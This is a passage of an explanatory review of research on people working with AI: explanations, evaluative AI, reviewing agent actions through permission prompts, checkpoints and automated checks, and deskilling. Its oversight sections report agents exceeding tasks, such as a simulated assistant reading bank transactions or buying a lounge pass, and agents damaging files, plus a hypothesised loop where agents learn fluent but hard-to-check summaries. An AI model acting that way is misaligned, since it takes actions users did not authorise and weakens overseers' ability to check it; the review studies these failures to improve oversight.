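One likely reason is that an explanation supports the answer it comes with, and the reasons for a wrong diagnosis can sound as good as those for a right one. Checking them also takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whom Kornowicz cites, suggest that people weigh this effort against the benefit and sometimes decide not to check. The court assistant described earlier made checking easy because it pointed to a line in the case file. But many explanations are just charts of the factors behind a prediction, which even data scientists have struggled to interpret.

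Kornowicz measured the drawbacks of such explanations. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The AI recommended a probability and, as evidence, gave a chart and a short text showing which facts had raised or lowered it.

| What participants saw | Seconds per estimate | Brier score (lower is better) |
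|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 41 | 0.173 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 57 | 0.201 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 56 | 0.185 |
| Evidence on request, without a recommendation | 52 | 0.230 |

People took 16 seconds longer per estimate when the recommendation came with evidence, and their scores did not improve. The three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it. The differences in Brier score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154), and four estimates per person give only a rough measure of accuracy.

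### Does it help to state uncertainty?

People can read a probability in almost no time and use it to see which cases deserve a closer look. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who saw the AI's estimate were more accurate and slightly faster than people without it. But people can't tell from a probability why a case is doubtful, and it is useful only if it falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. It can also anchor people's judgements, so it does little to protect their independence.

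An AI can also express doubt by showing several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of answers built to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A clear image might get one answer and a blurred image three, from which the person chooses. Kornowicz reports that Cresswell and colleagues (2024) improved people's accuracy at classifying images this way. Kornowicz also describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues (2023) showed the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the participant to be right, but always showed its explanation. Participants thought more independently and accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

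### What is evaluative AI?

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and does not need to recommend one. A doctor who suspects influenza could ask what supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for pneumonia. She decides which possibilities to explore, and Miller hopes she will rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation. Benk's hypothesis-driven design, described earlier, follows this idea.

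Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | any other hypothesis)]

Suppose houses fall equally into low, medium and high price bands, and a good location is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the others. The weight of a good location is then log 2, which is positive, so it supports "high". It raises the odds of a high price from 1:2 (33%) to 1:1 (50%). If the house is also new, and newness is three times as common among high-priced houses, the odds rise to 3:1 (75%). This assumes that location and age are unrelated within each group. A fact that is rarer among high-priced houses has a negative weight and counts against "high".

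In the main experiment, 302 people judged which of three price bands each of 12 houses belonged to. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence with the answer hidden. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three bands, also without an answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three bands |
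|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw the AI's answer agreed with it almost as often when it was wrong (74%) as when it was right (82%). The evaluative group agreed with it 53% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, so they were better at telling its good judgements from its bad ones. Hiding the answer without covering the other bands worked badly because participants often couldn't tell which band the evidence was about, so they ignored it and used their own knowledge.

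The evaluative group's Brier score was better by a small but statistically significant margin. Anyone who put 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25, which beats the average of all three groups.

Every group in Le and colleagues' experiment had evidence to read, which may explain why their times didn't differ. This is consistent with Kornowicz's experiment, where people with evidence took about the same time with a recommendation (57 seconds) as without one (56 seconds). Reading the evidence seems to cause the delay, whether or not a recommendation comes with it.

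### Does hiding the verdict help when the AI is usually right?

Evaluative AI has an advantage when the AI is wrong half the time. The evaluative group matched the AI's wrong answers 21 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's answer, but also matched its right answers 7 points less often. At these rates, if everyone in both groups who rejected a wrong price band then picked the right one, the evaluative design would produce more correct answers only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. If only half of them picked the right band, the threshold would be about 61%.

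The AI in Kornowicz's experiment was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample (75%), so this calculation would predict little or no benefit there. The two experiments used different tasks, and people may treat a better AI differently, but the experiments are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

The version with evidence on request came closest to Miller's proposal, and it had the worst average score. Of the 91 people who used it, 63% opened the evidence for all four strangers, usually viewing both sides within seconds of each other. Advice on request protects procedural independence only if people form a view before they ask for it, which the button allows but gives them no particular reason to do.

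Evidence can also mislead people as much as a verdict can. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw this display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". People can also easily work out the AI's verdict, because when the bands are equally common, it is the band with the largest total weight. Although people who use evaluative AI do more of the weighing themselves, they can still repeat its errors.

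*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Participants in Kornowicz's experiment did not report more effort, but they made only four estimates each, and a doctor with a full clinic might report more. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), a position paper that sets out a research agenda, Yin, Miller and colleagues propose a more ambitious version in which several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate each hypothesis and people can contest their arguments.

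### Can an AI guide the work without supplying the conclusion?

A good colleague sometimes helps most by asking about something you have overlooked. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested an interface that does something similar. The 800 online participants represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. To prepare for a negotiation with a militia member who controlled access to the camp, they had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, about 7,000 words in all.

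The researchers randomly assigned them to four interfaces:

- **Documents only:** the case files and a notepad.
- **Chatbot:** the same, plus an AI assistant that had the files.
- **Finished analysis:** the chatbot, plus an AI-written analysis under headings from a professional negotiators' manual, such as each side's underlying interests, their common ground and the limits they would not cross.
- **Shared analysis:** the chatbot and the same headings, which started empty and filled up as the participant discussed the case. The system pointed out a neglected area, and participants could accept or reject later changes.

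Participants then answered written questions about the case. They could no longer see the documents but kept their notes, conversations and any AI analysis. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points a thorough answer should cover, and a language model scored the answers against that list.

Access to AI in any form raised coverage by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.1). The two interfaces with professional headings added 2.4 points over the plain chatbot (0.1 to 4.6). People with the shared analysis covered 3.2 points more than those with the finished one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). They also found that preparation took slightly less effort, and they asked the AI to do a wider range of analysis. People with the finished version may have spent much of their effort reading it.

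These gains are modest, given that participants with the finished analysis could consult it while they answered. Neither set of headings made people noticeably better at foreseeing what could go wrong with their own proposals. Because everyone had 15 minutes, the experiment doesn't show whether any interface saves time. Only about half of those assigned to each interface finished the study, and the share differed between interfaces, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

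Participants felt equally in control with all four interfaces, but those who had AI felt less ownership of the work. These feelings are a poor measure of independence, since most analysts in the coin-flip trial considered the recommendation their own. Participants' messages to the AI are more informative, and only 2.4% of the 2,992 asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim. Without AI, experienced negotiators did better than novices, but with AI they did not. The AI may have helped novices catch up, or experienced negotiators may have stopped using some of what they knew.

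### Should an AI argue both sides?

The agents in the coin-flip trial argued for only one side. According to Cornelißen, the researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the expert's view before offering their own. They also suggest that agents make it obvious when the work has reached a judgement call, that experts state their own assumptions, and that organisations decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for those choices.

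The trial did not test these remedies. Asking for the expert's view first is a human-first workflow, which has had mixed results. Asking first might achieve little if the agent then argued only against the expert's answer, since analysts who had already taken a position often gave it up when the agent objected.

*Argumentative Experience* (Lease, 2024) describes a related experiment that compared two ways of presenting both sides of controversial topics: a debate between AI-generated characters and a system that retrieved material on two opposing positions. The debate did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their prior beliefs, although it did reduce some individual bias. But both systems showed opposing views, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether hearing two sides is better than hearing one. People also tend to have firm opinions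 on controversial topics, while many of the analysts had probably not yet formed a view on how to measure farm productivity.

Researchers could use the coin-flip method to answer this question. Half of the agents would argue for their assigned option, and the other half would make the best case for both options before stating a preference. If the second approach works, analysts whose agents were assigned opposite options should disagree less. Researchers should also record how long analysts take, because two good arguments take longer to read than one, and an analyst without an opinion may simply ask the agent which option it prefers.

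### When is a direct answer better?

Withholding a good answer takes time and can reduce accuracy. At 16 extra seconds per case, someone who handles 200 cases a day would spend almost an hour more each day reading evidence. If the AI in the house-price experiment had been right 90% of the time, the evaluative group would have been about 4 percentage points less accurate than the group that saw the AI's answer, given the rates and the assumption used above.

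In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort through emails that staff have reported as possible scams. The agent gave a verdict with an explanation and put the queue in order of priority. Analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Bono works for Microsoft. Some of the speed gain comes from the ordering, because analysts who receive the malicious emails first will find more of them per minute regardless of the advice. But Bono found that the explanations also contributed to efficiency, so they can be worth the time they take to read on some tasks.

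Developers of general-purpose AI assistants face the same choice, and their published rules for model behaviour support both sides. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. But Anthropic also wants frank, substantive help, and it accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and not a programming lesson. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own and tells them to express uncertainty where it should affect what the user does. It also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer.

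These instructions conflict when an analyst asks which measure of productivity to use. A one-line recommendation is quick and frank, but it does little to encourage independent thinking. The agent could recommend yield per hectare and add that a board worried about costs should prefer yield per unit of cost. The extra sentence would take a few seconds to read, and the analyst would at least learn that there was a choice to make.

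## How can people review AI agents that work faster than they do?

A person can read one recommendation in seconds or minutes, but an AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a day, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Each action may depend on earlier ones. A faster agent gives the reviewer more actions to check in the same amount of time.

### How much time is there for each action?

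If one person spends eight hours a day reviewing the 400 actions an agent proposes, she has 72 seconds for each. If the agent becomes ten times faster, she has about 7 seconds. If she checks only the 40 riskiest of the 400 actions, she has 12 minutes for each.

Suppose also that 10 of the 400 actions are harmful, and that she recognises half of the harmful ones if she spends 72 seconds on each action, but 90% if she spends 12 minutes. If she checks all 400, she stops 5 of the harmful ones. If she checks only the top 40, she stops about 7 when the list contains 8 harmful actions, but fewer than 4 when it contains 4. Checking the shorter list is safer only if it contains at least 6 of the 10 harmful actions.

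A reviewer who checks only the actions ranked as risky is less likely to catch harmful ones if the agent does the ranking. An agent that misclassifies a folder as holding only temporary files will propose deleting it and also rate the deletion as safe. The deletion then stays off the reviewer's list, so she can't catch it however carefully she checks the other actions. A separate model, or a fixed rule that sends every deletion to a person, would share fewer of the agent's errors.

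Separate risk scores can also fail on hard cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The system could stop every dangerous action only by stopping almost every harmless one too.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only 64% of the actions. Reviewing more made the system less safe because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention. No people took part, and the result follows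 from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show how many actions a real person can review before tiring.

### Do people notice a dangerous action?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

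In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in an artificial environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands instead of 89.0%. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

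Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than working developers. The comparison doesn't include how often the check blocks harmless commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't work but points out that the check misses 11% of dangerous commands.

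People also approve unwanted actions when there are few to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants reviewed every action, some reviewed only those an AI had flagged, and others set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action.

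| | Every action | AI flags some | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Person-time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Cutting the number of approval requests didn't make people stricter. Those who set standing rules chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% of those who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison with the group that set standing rules is also less reliable because all later recruits joined that group.

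A permission request may not contain enough information for a good decision, because what the reviewer needs to know may lie outside the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Reading a customer list and sending an email can both be harmless, but not if the email contains the list. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear.

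### How do the other forms of review compare?

A person can also review the agent's plan, selected steps, the work as it happens or the finished result.

| What the person reviews | Speed | Accuracy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | The agent waits at every step | Can prevent harm if the person is still paying attention | Little time to form a view of each action |
| The plan | One early pause | Catches misunderstandings but not mistakes in carrying out the plan | The person can sketch an approach first |
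| Consequential steps | A few pauses | Can prevent serious harm if the system recognises these steps | Time for a separate judgement, but only on these steps |
| Work in progress, with power to interrupt | No pauses, but constant attention | Depends on noticing errors in time | The person follows the agent's approach |
| The finished result | No pauses, but perhaps a lot to redo | Too late for irreversible actions | The person starts from the agent's answer |

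Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. A plan is easier to understand than a command, but it also contains more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

Plans cover the problems that most often make developers interrupt a coding agent. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Their most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands, but 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

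Checkpoints save time mainly by catching early errors. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of a minute each and makes a mistake at the second. If a person checks only the final result, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a checkpoint after step five, it has to redo only four. If the mistake comes at step ten, the checkpoint adds review time without reducing the rework.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints using the error rate of each step and the time needed to check, diagnose and redo the work. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on tasks such as online shopping and image editing. Checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. They saved about 29% of the time when errors came early but added 4.5% when errors came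 late. The agent's work took up most of the time, so the saving was largely in elapsed time. People spent more time confirming steps but less time working out what had gone wrong.

People who review only the finished result can also miss what the agent did to produce it. For example, a command may expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reading the code is also becoming impractical, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person is receiving a notification and no longer has control.

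### How does supervision change with experience?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with about 5% for new users.

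Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an agent with more freedom also gives people more occasions to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). People who dislike working with agents may also have stopped using them long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting.

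The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it asked the user to choose between approaches. These pauses give the user a real decision, although the coin-flip trial suggests that many would adopt whichever approach the agent favoured.

Only 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. At that rate, 400 actions would include about three irreversible ones, and a reviewer could spend more than two hours on each in an eight-hour day. But Claude classified the actions, so a system that used the same judgement to choose which ones to review could miss those Claude misunderstood.

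Anthropic reports that by June 2026, users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed, so the agent could act without their approval. The company made the automated check the default on most individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

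### Does it help to decide before the results are visible?

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested human checkpoints in AI-assisted social science. In one version, AI agents proposed research questions, chose methods, analysed data and wrote papers without human decisions. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics instead, and a person decided at three points: which question to study, whether the method was sound and whether to publish. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the estimates, so they could not pick a question or method because it gave an attractive result.

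Each version completed 100 runs, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal method was credible and whether its conclusions were consistent with its results. They found critical failures in 72% of the runs without checkpoints and 16% of the runs with them. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China (88% without checkpoints, 16% with them), which were probably rare in the AI's training data.

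In one run, the agents proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began. Early drafts played this down, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to publish.

The scoring counts such a refusal as a success. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but a system that refused everything would have no failures. The causal method was flawed in 35% of the runs with checkpoints, more than twice the overall failure rate, so at least 19 of these 100 runs had a flawed method but weren't counted as failures. On this criterion alone, the version with checkpoints failed about half as often as the version without them (35% against 69%), a smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

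Some of the improvement came from the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in another 80 runs, with 20 for each combination.

| Failure rate | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, seven runs failed without checkpoints and four failed with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers used one AI model and didn't measure how long people spent at the checkpoints. People judged independently of the results, but the AI had proposed the questions and methods they were judging.

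### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities their supervisors need. A supervisor has to follow a long stream of actions while doing her own work. As approvals become routine, she pays less attention and loses track of what the agent is doing. She also practises the underlying task less, so she is least prepared when a rare failure requires her to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

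They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who accepts any fluent summary rewards the agent for writing fluent summaries. Later versions may then be harder to check even though they are easier to approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Their study is based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners.

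Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses for thought. An agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, require explicit verification before a consequential step, and group related actions so that people can judge them together. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers should also avoid rewarding sheer output and could plant known errors to test whether supervisors still notice them.

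The paper's argument is strongest on attention, where the tester experiment is consistent with it. The evidence for lasting skill loss comes largely from other kinds of automation, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Nobody has tested the proposed measures together. Several would take up people's time, and tracking supervisors' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act.

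### Can fewer reviews be better?

In Anthropic's view, people don't need to approve every action an agent takes if they can intervene when it matters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

Fewer reviews could also make each judgement more independent. With 12 minutes per action, a reviewer can look at the files and decide what she would do before reading the agent's reasons, whereas in 72 seconds she can do little more than react to those reasons. But nobody judges the other 360 actions, so the automated check on them has to be good.

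Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. The remaining disagreement is whether someone who sees only a tenth of the work will understand it well enough to judge that tenth. Ting Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests alone don't produce better decisions. An employer could test this by planting a few harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the 40 and comparing how many its reviewers catch with how many they catch when they must approve all 400.

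## Is independent judgement worth its cost when the AI is more accurate?

Saving human attention for the cases that need it makes sense only if human judgement improves the result. If the AI is usually right and people can't tell when it is wrong, their judgement makes decisions slower and less accurate.

People can be fairly good at spotting an AI's errors and still lower accuracy by overriding it. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A radiologist overrides it on 60 scans, and the AI was wrong on 15 of those. She finds errors five times as often as she would by picking scans at random (25% rather than 5%). But she corrects 15 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92% and 30 more patients get a wrong result. A hospital that insists on her independent judgement needs to be able to justify those extra errors to patients.

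### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does something similar for generative AI. Both use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

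| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 comparisons, mostly older AI | 1,955 comparisons, generative AI |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They also did worse on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) than on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), though the creative gain was not statistically significant.

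Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People using the AI came close to that limit on the birds but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

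These results are strong evidence against giving people advice from a better AI and letting them decide. They provide much less evidence about routing or separate judgements, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the researchers call this exploratory.

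The newer analysis also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its comparisons included how the AI performed alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception to the average. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

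People may also do badly in experiments because they have no chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Only 10 included conditions that gave participants feedback by telling them the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone without feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better with it (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments randomised feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment randomised feedback and payment together, and people became more selective about the chatbot's answers.

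### Do experts correct an AI as they would a colleague?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

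| Average distance from the fair grade after review | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected unfairly harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. The researchers estimated that 22% more of the harshness remained, after adjusting for differences between teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. The AI label made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected lenient grades.

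In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness from an AI as competence. The evidence for this is mixed, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's even when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done.

The label mattered less than the suggested grade. Even when the suggestion came from a colleague, teachers' final grades were on average well over a point away from the fair grade, which they could have worked out from the list. Some teachers may have disagreed with the benchmark, for example by giving a weak pupil credit for effort. But if professionals only partly correct a visible error, a hospital or school can't assume that its staff will correct subtler ones.

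### Does everyone need to judge independently to detect a failing AI?

One reason to keep independent judgement is that an AI's accuracy can fall without warning. In the earlier worked example, the human-first workflow lowered accuracy in ordinary times but protected it when the AI failed.

People may be poor at noticing such failures, as the doctors listening to heart sounds were, and reliance may make this worse. Spatola (2026) describes his own research on this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. In that research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors.

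An audit can provide much of the same protection against AI failure while giving up less. Suppose a clinic reads 200 scans a day and the AI's accuracy drops from 85% to 50%. In the worked example, the human-first workflow was 80% accurate normally and 72% accurate during the failure. Compared with using the AI alone, it would therefore make 10 more errors on a normal day and 44 fewer on a day when the AI was failing.

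Suppose that experts check 10 of the AI's answers each day and so discover the failure within two days. The human-first workflow would then be more accurate overall only if a new failure occurred about every eleven days. In this example, independent judgement is much more worthwhile on a sample of cases than on all of them.

The calculation assumes a sudden, large failure and experts who can establish the right answer quickly. The clinic also needs people who are still good enough to do the checking and to take over while somebody repairs the software.

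### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results.

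Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so the fall may have other causes. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. If doctors used the AI more often for higher-risk patients, detection would fall among the rest without any loss of skill. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. However, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and this difference would tend to raise detection. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't fall.

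A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no lasting change (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
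| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. A loss of attention might therefore appear while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. However, the confidence interval for this group is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

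The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning because it includes a randomised experiment, which Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and a control group had only ordinary materials such as textbooks. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that practice scores were higher than the control group's by 48% with the basic chatbot and by 127% with the hint version. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the basic chatbot scored 17% worse than the control group, while those who had used the hint version largely avoided this loss.

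The students' practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned, but the design of the AI made a large difference. Two smaller experiments point the same way:

- **Programming.** Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice software engineers access to AI. As *Brainrot* (2026) reports, those with access understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly faster either.
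- **Logic puzzles.** In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. How much they kept reasoning for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. But people chose when to ask, so those who struggled with the puzzles may simply have asked more.

These experiments show people failing to acquire a skill, which is different from an expert losing one. The results also vary between settings. Tsipursky cites a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI.

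A skill may also stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. Zhou cites a review of 44 colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If the AI is always available, patients may be better off even if their doctors' unaided skill declines.

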